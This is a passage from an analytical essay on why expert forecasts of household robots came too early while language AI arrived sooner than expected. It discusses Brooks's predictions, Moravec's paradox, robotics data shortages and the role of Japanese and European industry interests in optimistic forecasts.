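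Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they offer several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to forecast when four particular ones would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), and thinking about real jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions said to ignore adoption. Others may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". If so, the researchers did sense that physical work would be slow to automate, but only when the wording reminded them of it.

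The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance of reaching a milestone would hit 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Both kinds of answer are points on the same curve, but in 2023 the first method gave 17 years for machines that can do every task and the second gave 34. Nobody knows which is more accurate, so the published dates average the two. The wording alone could account for an error of two or three years on a single milestone.

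### Brooks's forecasts

Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and now sells warehouse robots through Robust.AI. In *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks 2018), published on 1 January 2018, he observed that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He made dated predictions about driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050.

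| Forecast | Date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limited hours | not before 2021 | San Francisco, 2022 |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city that pick up and drop off anywhere | not before 2032 | San Francisco, 2024, with remote helpers |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | about ten cities |
| Robot that gives old people several kinds of physical help | not before 2028 | none |
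| Robot that takes a parcel from the van to inside the front door | demonstration not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | none |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 to 2040 | not due |
| The "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | language models, 2023, if they count |
| Conversational agent that keeps long-term context and isn't repetitive | demonstration not before 2023, in use 2025 | 2024, if stored notes count |

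Most of Brooks's dates are of the form "no earlier than", so they are wrong only if the thing arrives early. If a robot that washes and dresses people arrives in 2070, "not before 2028" will still be correct. The median dates in the 2016 survey could prove too early or too late, so Brooks's long run of correct scores doesn't show that he was a better forecaster than the researchers, only that he avoided their most common error about robots. He partly makes up for the one-sided format by marking some correct forecasts as too optimistic.

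### Driverless taxis

Carmakers and technology companies were far too optimistic about driverless cars. Brooks keeps a list of 20 forecasts that their executives had made by 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 were due by the end of 2025 and that none of those had come true. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

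Brooks's own forecasts did better, with one important exception. In 2024 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless taxis to everyone in San Francisco. Brooks admits the service looks and feels like the one he had ruled out before 2032. But he doesn't count his forecast as wrong, because remote staff advise the cars when they get stuck.

Brooks has some evidence for this. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for human confirmation that some cars blocked junctions while they waited. Brooks (2020) includes a note from January 2019 that "driverless" rules out a person operating the car remotely, so he did not invent the condition later to save his score.

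However, he has not applied the condition consistently. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (July 2026) relaxed his definition to allow services like Waymo's when he scored the forecast about 50 cities, which held under either definition. Under the relaxed definition, the forecast for 2032 was eight years too pessimistic. This score is fairer because Waymo's remote staff answer questions and suggest routes but don't steer, and passengers ride with nobody at the wheel. Brooks can reasonably object that Waymo has sometimes dropped him off away from his house, so "anywhere" is not quite true.

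Brooks's caution about the spread of robot taxis has held up. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to add five more in 2026, and by the spring all five new cities had their first public riders. To reach 50 cities before 2028, it would have to grow fivefold in a year. It also took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and that in 1987 he first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway. Even the most successful robot vehicle has taken almost 40 years to get from a research talk to a small share of one city's traffic.

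### Robots in homes

Brooks scored his forecasts about care and parcel robots 18 months early because he saw no real progress towards either. He also wrote that nobody had solidly demonstrated even one of the care tasks he named, such as getting someone out of bed. That is true only of robots that do the job alone, since some Japanese care homes already use transfer aids operated by a carer.

He also expected that no laboratory would have a robot able to cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary American home before 2026, and he reported in July that nobody had shown one. His reasons for doubting humanoids, which concern touch and the forces of a moving body, are more specific than anything in the survey. They also suit his business, because Robust.AI's robots have wheels. But his bleak forecasts for care robots didn't help him sell anything, so a commercial interest in robots doesn't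 always make a forecaster optimistic.

### What Brooks made of language models

Brooks scores his forecast of a "next big thing" as correct, though he admits he had no idea it would be language models. The score is generous, because he forecast something beyond deep learning and language models are deep neural networks. In January 2022 he had rejected the leading candidates because they all came out of deep learning. A year later, just after the release of ChatGPT, Brooks (2023) reported in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* that many people favoured "neuro-symbolic" systems, which combine neural networks with hand-written rules and symbols. He settled on language models only in January 2024.

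The roboticist is too hard on himself about his forecast for a conversational agent. He wrote in January 2026 that he had been too optimistic, because language models work only from the text in front of them and have no memory of past events. But OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a store of notes about each user in 2024, and in 2025 it let the program draw on all of a user's past chats. These features are cruder than human memory, but they carry context from one month to the next, as the forecast required. On that reading, his date of 2025 for a product in use was accurate, and five years closer than the date Japanese experts gave for a similar machine.

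His commentary was much less accurate than the dates he predicted. In 2020 he called the achievements of machine learning "rather pathetic compared to human performance", and in January 2023 he saw "lots of froth" and little reliable new technology. A year later he warned that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might come soon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). It had not come by December 2026. In 2026 he acknowledged that AI coding assistants had made real progress.

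Brooks went wrong by expecting language software to spread about as slowly as machines do. As late as August 2026, he wrote that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, even though copying it costs nothing. That may still prove true for companies that have to reorganise their work around it. But ChatGPT spread around the world in less than three years, on phones and computers people already owned.

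## Judging what is hard for machines by what is hard for people

The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey had no robots to sell, yet they expected a machine to fold laundry four years before one could write a good school essay. A common explanation is that people judge what is hard for a machine by what is hard for themselves. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. People rate a task as hard if it takes them effort or if few people do it well.
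2. They expect the same tasks to be hard for machines.
3. Lifting a cup takes less effort than writing an essay.
4. So they expect robots that handle objects to arrive before software that writes.

Erdil (2024) suggests in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that effortless skills look simple because people rate a skill by how far the best performers are ahead of the average. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nearly everyone can pick up a cup, so nobody admires that skill.

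Experimental evidence also suggests that people apply this ranking to machines. In *Human Learning about AI Performance*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) asked people how well AI would do on standard mathematics questions. Participants expected it to do worse on the questions that people find harder, and after seeing it fail an easy one, they expected it to fail the harder ones too. That would be sensible reasoning about a pupil, but the AI's results did not correlate with how hard people find the questions.

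The argument fits the 2016 survey quite well but Japan's 2015 survey badly. Talking takes people no more effort than lifting a cup, so experts who went by effort should have been confident about machine conversation. The experts in the Japanese survey doubted it more than a system that would let old people live without a carer. Many professional forecasters also knew that human effort is a poor guide to what machines find difficult. Frey and Osborne, for example, treated the handling of objects as a bottleneck to automation.

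### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known warning against judging what is hard for machines by what is hard for people. His observation, known as Moravec's paradox, was that it was fairly easy to make a computer match an adult at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard, perhaps impossible, to make one see and move as well as a one-year-old.

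*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and mechanical arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs were already about as good as first-year college students, but the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely.

Moravec's explanation is that our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, though they had nothing to compare themselves with until computers arrived. He estimated that an ordinary computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

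This was a clear reason to doubt forecasts of household robots, but it left the outlook for language uncertain. Language evolved recently, which suggests it should be easy for machines. But people speak without knowing how they do it, and conversation takes common sense, which Moravec grouped with perception among the things computers did worst. Writers classed language as easy only after the software had improved. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists translation among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines, and Erdil attributes chatbots' fluency to the recent origin of language.

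The paradox didn't stop Moravec himself from expecting robots too soon.

| Made | Forecast | Date | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | General-purpose robots that can clean bathrooms and cook meals from fresh ingredients | 2000–2010 | none (at least +16) |
| 1991 | Robots that reason like people | 2030–2040 | not due |
| 1998 | Small vacuum robots for the mass market | 2005 | 2002 (−3) |
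| 1998 | More capable multipurpose robots | 2010 | none (at least +16) |

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec admitted that the lack of household robots was the one big exception to the success of his earlier short-term forecasts, and he forecast such robots again for 2010.

Moravec made this mistake because he thought robots mainly lacked computing power. By his estimate, a useful household robot needed a billion operations per second and a human brain did the equivalent of ten trillion. In his 1988 book, he expected computers with humanlike performance to cost $10,000 by about 2028. In 2017 a graphics card that could do ten trillion operations per second cost $700. Erdil's estimate for the brain is 10 to 1,000 times higher than Moravec's, but even phones long ago passed the billion he thought a household robot needed. Since the robots didn't arrive early along with the computing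 power, they must have lacked something else.

### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that people know more than they can tell. In 2014 the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which tasks computers had not taken over. A programmer has to write down every step, so a computer can do bookkeeping, which follows rules people can state, but not a task that people perform without being able to explain how. Autor's examples included both breaking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph.

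Polanyi's paradox therefore implied that robots and language software would both be slow to arrive, but only robots were. Autor saw two ways around the problem. Engineers could simplify a machine's surroundings until it needed no judgement, as they do in factories, or a program could work out the unstated rules from examples. He reported that researchers disagreed about how far learning from examples would go, and he found the existing tools inconsistent.

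Dependence on unstated knowledge is also a poor way to tell manual work from office work. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had language models score 19,000 American work tasks on several properties, including how much they depend on unstated knowledge. That dependence tended to be higher in better-paid jobs. A forecaster who relied on Polanyi's paradox alone would therefore have had as much reason to doubt that software could do a senior manager's work as to doubt that robots could do a cleaner's.

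### Is Moravec's paradox true?

In January 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued that Moravec's paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he writes that nobody has tested it. A test would measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, and plot one against the other. If the paradox is true, the tasks that are hardest for people should be easiest for AI.

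The result depends on which tasks go into the sample. Computers can easily measure the brightness of an image or play noughts and crosses, which people also find easy. Predicting hit songs or share prices is hard for both people and computers. AI researchers rarely discuss such tasks, because the easy ones are dull and nobody makes progress on the hard ones. They discuss football, which people can play and robots can't, and searching the web, which computers do far better than people.

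Suppose there are 400 tasks, each either easy or hard for people and either easy or hard for machines, with 100 tasks in each of the four combinations. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is then zero. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the correlation among the rest is −1, which looks like a perfect paradox but results only from leaving those tasks out.

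Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it can't predict which of them they will solve next. Computer vision was a standard example of something hard for machines until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. Most of the ideas behind that breakthrough existed before Moravec's book, but researchers had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, so Narayanan thinks it is a mistake to rely on the paradox for reassurance about manual jobs.

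Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec admired reasoning programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks, but these worked only in small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about law or science needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Perhaps nobody can build abstract thought separately from the much older abilities it depends on. Narayanan suspects that a shortage of knowledge about the world and of quick ways to check answers holds AI back in such fields.

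Some later evidence supports him. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares how hard individual puzzles of the same type, such as mazes or Sudoku, were for people and for three AI models. The average correlations were between 0.59 and 0.72, so the puzzles that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too. Within one kind of abstract problem, human effort can be a fairly good guide to what is hard for machines.

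The best reply is that Moravec was comparing the physical world with abstract problems, and wasn't making a claim about all tasks. Several readers made this point in comments on AI as Normal Technology. One noted that 32 bytes can record the position of the pieces on a chessboard, while exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could not fully describe the physical state of a flower. Another complained that Narayanan uses "hard" for tasks that are difficult to learn, take a long time or are merely unpleasant.

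Selection is also less of a problem for forecasters than for scientists, because forecasters ask mostly about tasks that people can do and machines can't do yet. Nobody asked Japan's experts when a computer would play noughts and crosses, for example, because computers already could. A rule that works only for tasks machines can't do yet would still have been useful to forecasters.

In December 2024, Erdil used the paradox to forecast which work machines would take over first. He listed mathematics and scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and parts of management. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to take longer to automate. Two years later, he looks right about mathematics, software and the manual trades, although models are still poor at inventing research methods. He deserves only moderate credit, because much of this was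 already visible by 2024.

Schaal built his index on Erdil's version of the theory. It correlates at 0.72 with an earlier index of how exposed jobs are to language models, and has no positive correlation with the indices that economists made before such models existed. But language models supplied the scores for his index and many of those for the earlier one, so their agreement doesn't test whether either index matches what happened to the jobs.

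Narayanan is right to criticize the broad saying that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI, but the narrower claim that useful robot hands would take longer to develop than abstract reasoning has held up since 1988.

### A hundred thousand years of reading

Another explanation, which doesn't depend on how the brain evolved, is that training data was easier to get for language than for robots. Language software learned from text that people had already put online, where anyone could copy it in bulk. The text also provides its own feedback, because the next word shows whether the model's prediction was right. There was no comparable record of what people do with their hands. Collecting a robot's experience requires running a real machine in real time, often with a person steering it.

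In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (August 2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large model. The largest robot dataset of the kind needed to train such a model held about one year of recordings.

A rough check gives a similar figure from text alone. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. At 240 words a minute, day and night, reading them would take

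11,250,000,000,000 ÷ 240 ÷ 525,600 ≈ 89,000 years,

where 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year.

Goldberg calculates that at the current rate of data collection, a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. He expects it sooner, and the calculation rests on some doubtful assumptions. An hour of reading may teach a model more or less than an hour of movement teaches a robot. A robot may need less data than a chatbot, especially if it starts from a model already trained to recognize objects such as cups. Companies can also collect data faster than they do now.

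In November 2025 the American start-up Generalist said it had 270,000 hours of recordings of objects being handled in homes, warehouses and workplaces. That is about 31 years, which reduces Goldberg's ratio from 100,000 to about 3,200. In the same week, MIT (2025) advertised a talk by Goldberg that still gave the gap as 100,000-fold. Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would need about 1,700 years to close the rest of the gap, or about 12 years if its collection instead doubled in size every year.

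Robots may not always need as much data as they do now, since a child can pick up a cup after about a year of experience. Erdil's account of the brain suggests that evolution couldn't have stored this skill in the genome but could produce a brain that learns it quickly. He estimates that the human genome holds about 400 megabytes of information and the brain's connections about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. If he is right, the shortage of data and the evolutionary explanation are compatible, because robots need so much data only until engineers find a way for them to learn movement as efficiently as the brain does.

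Goldberg considers several ways to get more data. A simulated robot can practise day and night, which works well for learning to walk or fly but badly for learning to use hands. A grip depends on friction and on tiny changes in the shape of soft objects, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from two-dimensional images. Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on narrow jobs and save the data they record. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. These recordings cover only package handling, though, and a general-purpose robot needs more varied data.

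Moravec's explanation doesn't fit well with the difference between robots' legs and hands. Animals walked for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands like ours, so by his reasoning walking should be harder to copy. But in 2026 a humanoid ran a half-marathon faster than any person has, while robots still folded shirts slowly. Simulation explains the difference better, because engineers can use it to give a robot years of practice at running without building anything.

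### Learning without touch

Brooks thinks the companies building humanoids are collecting the wrong kind of data, however much of it they have. His essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip.

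Brooks compares touch with speech, pictures and text, the three areas where learning from huge datasets has worked best. For each of these, people had already invented ways to record and send what matters to another person. Telephone engineers, for example, worked out how much of a voice they could remove before the listener stopped understanding it. What remained was enough for a computer too. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch and play it back. Yet in 2025 Figure and Tesla said they would train their humanoids on videos of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

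The match experiment is weaker evidence than he suggests. The woman lit the match with numb fingertips, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand, but she had learned to strike matches with full feeling in her fingers. A robot that learns from video never has that sense of touch.

Recent robot models have done better than a strict reading of either Goldberg or Brooks would suggest. In April 2025 the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence tested a model called π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, in homes that were not in its training data. Its robots put dishes in sinks and tidied bedrooms, though not reliably. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included recordings of other kinds of robots, and pictures and text from the web.

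In November the company let a newer model practise and learn from its mistakes and from human corrections. On some of the hardest tasks, this roughly halved the failure rate, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours. Generalist reported the same month that its models improved predictably with more data, following a curve of the form

error = (c ÷ D)^α,

where D is the amount of data, and c and α are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Such a curve can be a mixed blessing. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would reduce the error by only about a fifth.

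The most direct test of Brooks's argument came from a challenge set by Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI. Holson had proposed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as hanging up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence published its attempts at several of them. Its robots, which had simple two-fingered grippers and no sense of touch, opened a lock with a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. They succeeded in about half of their attempts, but they still could not hang up the shirt.

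Brooks had accepted that robots can fold towels without touch, because the task tolerates errors of a centimetre or more. Putting a key in a lock requires more precision, so a robot that does it without touch shows that cameras are more useful than he expected. However, companies choose what to film, and a robot that fails to clean half the pans is not reliable enough for the job. The results support the view that robots improve with more data, but leave open whether cameras alone can make them reliable.

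### What a forecaster could have known in 2015

A forecaster in 2015 had good reasons to doubt that robots would advance quickly. Moravec's book was 27 years old, and the last of his dates for household robots had passed. The shortage of data was also visible. That September, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta of Carnegie Mellon reported that a robot had tried to grasp objects 50,000 times, far more than in earlier work of this kind. The attempts took 700 hours, or about 50 seconds each. A computer of the time could copy more text in 50 seconds than a person can read in a year.

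By 2009, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google had already argued that speech recognition and translation had done so well because people produce transcripts and translations anyway, which gives software plenty of examples. Robot data was slow to collect, so anyone who compared the two could have guessed that language software would pull ahead.

It would have been much harder to guess how far ahead of robots language AI would get, or that one program would do so many jobs. In May 2015 the researcher Andrej Karpathy published samples from small networks trained to predict text letter by letter. Their imitation Shakespeare had the right layout but made no sense. OpenAI did not publish systematic measurements of how language models improve with size, data and computing power until January 2020. A few months later it presented GPT-3, which could attempt a new task after seeing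 a few examples of it. The experts who predicted separate dates for interpreting, language teaching and bug fixing did not have those results, so their mistake was reasonable. It was much easier to excuse than the forecast that robots would nurse people at home within five years.

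## The interests of the robot industry and its ministries

The panel that forecast in 2009 that robots would nurse people at home within five years met at METI, the ministry that promotes Japan's robot industry. This suggests a second possible cause of the errors. Bodies that gained from spending on robots supplied the forecasts that justified it, and their interest may have made those forecasts too optimistic. They clearly supplied the forecasts, but it is harder to show that their interest inflated them, because someone who has spent thirty years building robots may sincerely believe in them.

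### Optimism and deliberate misstatement

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, met the same difficulty with railways and roads. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than planned, by 28% on average, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. They argued that honest mistakes would include overestimates as well as underestimates, and that planners would learn from them. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, in which planners believe their overly favourable figures, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they knowingly publish misleading figures to win approval.

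In interviews in the 1980s, some people who had worked on public transport schemes admitted to the American planning researcher Martin Wachs that they had repeatedly revised their forecasts until their superiors were satisfied. But one-sided errors don't prove that forecasters lied, because honest forecasts can also produce them if governments choose projects by their forecasts, as Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in 2013. Suppose that ten technologies will each sell 100 billion yen's worth a year, and that honest forecasts miss this figure in either direction with a standard deviation of 30 billion. The highest of the ten forecasts will be about 146 billion on average, so if a government funds that technology, sales will typically fall almost a third short of the forecast.

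The best evidence that forecasters knowingly overstated the prospects for robots would be a private forecast lower than the published one. It would be weaker evidence if an organisation forecast accurately when its members needed accurate figures but too high when it was asking for money. If companies invested their own money in line with the forecasts, or if people with nothing to gain made the same mistakes, that would suggest the forecasters' optimism was sincere.

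### From the robot association to the cabinet

The Japan Robot Association, the robot makers' trade body, predicted the size of five markets in its *Summary Report on Technology Strategy for Creating a "Robot Society"* (2001). It published the report just after its members had a record year, with production of 660 billion yen.

| Market (billion yen a year) | 2010 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 850 | 1,400 |
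| Bio-industries | 90 | 360 |
| Public sector | 290 | 990 |
| Medical and welfare | 260 | 1,100 |
| Home | 1,500 | 4,100 |
| Total | 2,990 | 7,950 |

The industry would have had to grow by about 16% a year to get from 660 billion yen to the total forecast for 2010. According to the Japan Robot Association's *50年のあゆみ*, a history of its first fifty years, production peaked at 730 billion yen in 2006 and by 2009 had fallen below its 1985 level. Orders first passed a trillion yen in 2021, which the association's president described as a long-held wish. The association's *2024 年度 事業報告書* (2025) estimates production in 2024 at 782 billion yen, a little over half of what the association had predicted for manufacturing robots alone in 2025. These statistics leave out much of what the 2001 forecast covered, such as communication tools and household equipment. A generous count could reach eight trillion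 yen by including enough smart appliances, but few buyers would call them robots.

Homes made up half of the predicted market, but in a table in the same report, the association rated Japan, the United States and Europe all "not competitive" in household robots. It judged each region on its ability to develop original products, export them, build a large local market and create new markets.

Within a few pages of its promises, the association admitted that markets the industry had expected earlier had failed to appear. It listed force control, touch sensors and many-fingered hands among the research that had never reached practical use. It then openly asked the government for tax benefits for robot users, deregulation, and public research on nuclear, space and disaster robots "in a bid to generate new markets".

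Thirteen years later the government was making the promises itself. In June 2014 Prime Minister Abe said he wanted to triple Japan's robot market to $22 billion by 2020 (Robohub, *Japan's new robotics push*, 2014). That September he opened the Robot Revolution Realization Council, a panel of 18 people from industry, universities and government. He told them that the key to growth with a shrinking workforce would be "a new industrial revolution led by robotics" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Robot Revolution Realization Council*, 2014). The chairman, Tamotsu Nomakuchi, had run Mitsubishi Electric, which makes robots, and later a state research institute that develops them.

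Another member was Junji Tsuda of Yaskawa, one of Japan's largest robot makers, and president of the robot association. In the association's history he recalls that Yaskawa sold 70% of its robots in Japan before the financial crisis and 70% abroad by 2013. He had an obvious reason to want a bigger home market, but he says he made a modest request to the council. He wanted Japan to train more system integrators, the firms that build a working production line around a robot, because the country had about 300 and Europe was said to have 3,000.

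Abe had already set the sales targets when the council began its work, which counts against the simplest version of the accusation. But the council's industrial members may have helped to shape the targets earlier, because the association and METI had worked together for decades.

### Who received the money

The 2015 strategy called for a robot project worth 100 billion yen, in which public money would attract private investment. It also set up the Robot Revolution Initiative, which the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) described as an organisation for promoting the strategy. The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization wanted the initiative to match robot makers with customers, plan international standards, propose changes to regulations and publicise successful uses. Makers and users would also share information there about the size of the market, so the same body would publicise robots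 and help estimate demand for them.

METI chose the robot association to distribute subsidies to companies that wanted to try robots. The association records budgets of 2.2 billion, 2.3 billion and 1.19 billion yen over three years, and another 1.39 billion for training system integrators. The subsidies covered up to two thirds of a small company's costs, some of which were for robots bought from the association's own members. This is a clear conflict of interest, although outside experts chose the winners and the association published about 300 cases, with expected payback times for those in the final year. Companies also wanted the grants, and in one round 243 applied and 55 succeeded.

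These sums were small for the big manufacturers. About 7 billion yen over three years is roughly 0.3% of what the industry produced in that time, which gave Yaskawa or Fanuc little motive to mislead anyone. Developers of care robots had much more at stake, since the government had spent far more on their machines than Japanese buyers did in a year. The worst forecasts were for the products that depended most on public money. This would be expected if financial interests had biased the forecasts, but low sales could also have led to the subsidies, because a product with few customers needs support whether or not anyone exaggerated its future.

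The industry still takes part in setting policy. In May 2025 the association wrote in its vision for 2050, *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* (2025), that robots would without doubt spread into many parts of society. Eight months later, in a paper setting up a new strategy council, *AI ロボティクス戦略検討会議の設置について* (2026), METI admitted that robots had not taken hold in construction, medical and nursing care, shops or logistics, because they did not meet users' needs well enough. The council's 20 members include the association's president, a Yaskawa manager and the secretary-general of the initiative from 2015, as well as people from a fire service, a tomato farm and a convenience-store chain. In a notice for a lecture on the new strategy, *フィジカル AI・ロボティクスの潮流と日本のとるべき戦略* (2026), the association told members that since the state was going to spend money on the field, the industry should sometimes lead the debate and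 obtain suitable policies.

### Europe's partnership

Europe's arrangement was more formal. In 2012 companies and research institutes founded euRobotics, an association in Brussels, to represent them in a partnership with the European Commission. The two sides signed a contract in December 2013 and launched the partnership, SPARC, at a Munich trade fair in June 2014. The Commission promised about €700 million and the members €2.1 billion, though the members' share counted their own research spending rather than payments into a common fund. The president of euRobotics, Bernd Liepert, worked for the German robot maker KUKA.

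Members of euRobotics wrote the research agenda and the roadmap that the Commission used when deciding which kinds of robot project to fund. Many of them then applied for the grants. Independent reviewers judged the applications, so members could not award themselves grants, but they had a large say in which topics the grants covered.

At the launch the Commission said that SPARC would create more than 240,000 jobs and raise Europe's share of the world robot market to 42%, which would be worth an extra €4 billion a year. The two figures do not fit together if the jobs are in the robot industry:

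€4,000,000,000 ÷ 240,000 ≈ €16,700 of extra sales per job.

That sum would not cover an average European worker's wages, let alone the cost of parts. So most of the jobs would have to be at companies that use robots, where nobody can tell which ones SPARC created. The market share is also hard to check. The Chinese company Midea bought most of KUKA in 2016 and 2017, and KUKA's robots then counted as European or Chinese depending on whether they were classified by factory or by owner.

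The partnership's forecast for the whole world was much more accurate. In its agenda, it predicted that yearly sales of robotics would rise from €22 billion to between €50 billion and €62 billion by 2020. The starting figure must include software and installation, because the robots themselves sold for far less. Sales of industrial robots came to about $13 billion in 2020. The industry often assumes that a complete system costs three times as much as the robot. If that is right, and service robots add $11 billion, the total for that pandemic year is about €45 billion, only a tenth below the low end of the forecast.

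Governments also used one another's programmes as reasons to spend. The Headquarters for Japan's Economic Revitalization cited SPARC, China's plans and an American research programme as evidence that rivals were catching up. It gave China's 2020 sales target for industrial robots as 3 trillion yuan (about $480 billion), more than 40 times what the world spent on industrial robots in 2014. The Chinese plan covered all "intelligent manufacturing equipment", so Japanese officials had probably exaggerated China's ambitions by mistake, applying a target for a far larger industry to robots alone.

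### How a promise turns into an obligation

Sociologists of expectations study this process by treating a forecast as an action that influences what other people do next. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, two Dutch researchers, described the usual sequence in the 1990s. Researchers promise that a technology will solve a problem. If funders find the promise attractive, they put it on their agenda. The agenda then becomes a requirement, because the people who took the money have to show progress and governments feel they must keep up with other countries. Nobody has to believe the original promise completely for this to happen, since a company may join only because its competitors have.

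In February 2015 the Robot Business Promotion Council, a group run from the office of Japan's robot association, welcomed the country's new robot strategy and repeated its sales targets for 2020. The council then worked backwards from that year. To impress the world in 2020, robots had to leave the prototype stage during fiscal 2019, so engineers and lawmakers had only until the end of fiscal 2018 to develop them and review the rules. The council based this schedule on the political deadline, without using any estimate of how long the engineering would take.

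The council also listed what the government had to do first. It wanted radio frequencies for robots, rules for letting them onto public roads, public bodies that would buy them, and faster decisions about which devices care insurance would cover. Most of these requests were reasonable, but with so many conditions attached, it was almost impossible to show that the promise had been broken, because the government would always have left at least one of them unmet.

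In his study of missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie observed that the engineers who built the systems knew their weak points, while people committed to a programme but further from the work were the most certain that it would succeed. These documents fit that pattern. In the technical chapter of the 2015 strategy, the officials and their advisers wrote that it was difficult to give a machine both the strength and the dexterity of a human arm at the same size and weight, and they doubted that robots could recognise soft objects by touch. But the general chapters looked forward to "daily life with robots" across Japan.

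In Flyvbjerg's terms, these papers show optimism and salesmanship, but they do not prove deliberate misstatement. There is no lower private forecast to compare with the public ones, and the papers list unsolved problems, which people trying to mislead a finance ministry do not usually do. But an interest can distort a forecast even when nobody lies. The association decided which markets to count and how widely to define a robot, and each time it chose the wider definition, the forecast grew and became harder to check.

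### Where the explanation fails

The robot industry's forecasts of factory robots are the clearest evidence against the theory. The International Federation of Robotics was close for most years and far too low for 2016. But the theory also predicts that the industry will be accurate where accuracy is useful to it. Manufacturers use the factory figures to plan production, and everyone can check them within three years, while nobody planned production around the 24-year forecast of home robots. The difference in accuracy could also have a simpler cause. The factory market had decades of sales records to extend and the home market had almost none, so an honest forecaster would have been just as wrong about home robots.

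The machine-learning researchers of 2016 had no stake in the robot industry, but they were also too optimistic about robots that fold laundry. Such interests are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the mistaken dates.

The interests of robot makers don't easily explain the consultancies' forecasts. Gartner earned its money from clients who bought software, and it overestimated chatbots about as badly as Japan's ministries overestimated care robots. McKinsey advised companies on both kinds of technology and in 2013 put a higher value on software for office work than on robots. Gartner's record does support a broader suspicion that forecasters expect too much of whatever their clients pay to hear about. That would explain exaggeration in both fields, but not why so many people expected too little of language software.

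The industry's interests therefore explain the size of the market claims better than they explain when experts expected machines to work. An official defending a budget needs a large market in the near future, and both the sums and the deadlines in the Japanese plans seem chosen to meet that need. The experts who answered questionnaires had much less reason to please anyone.

### Who spoke for language technology?

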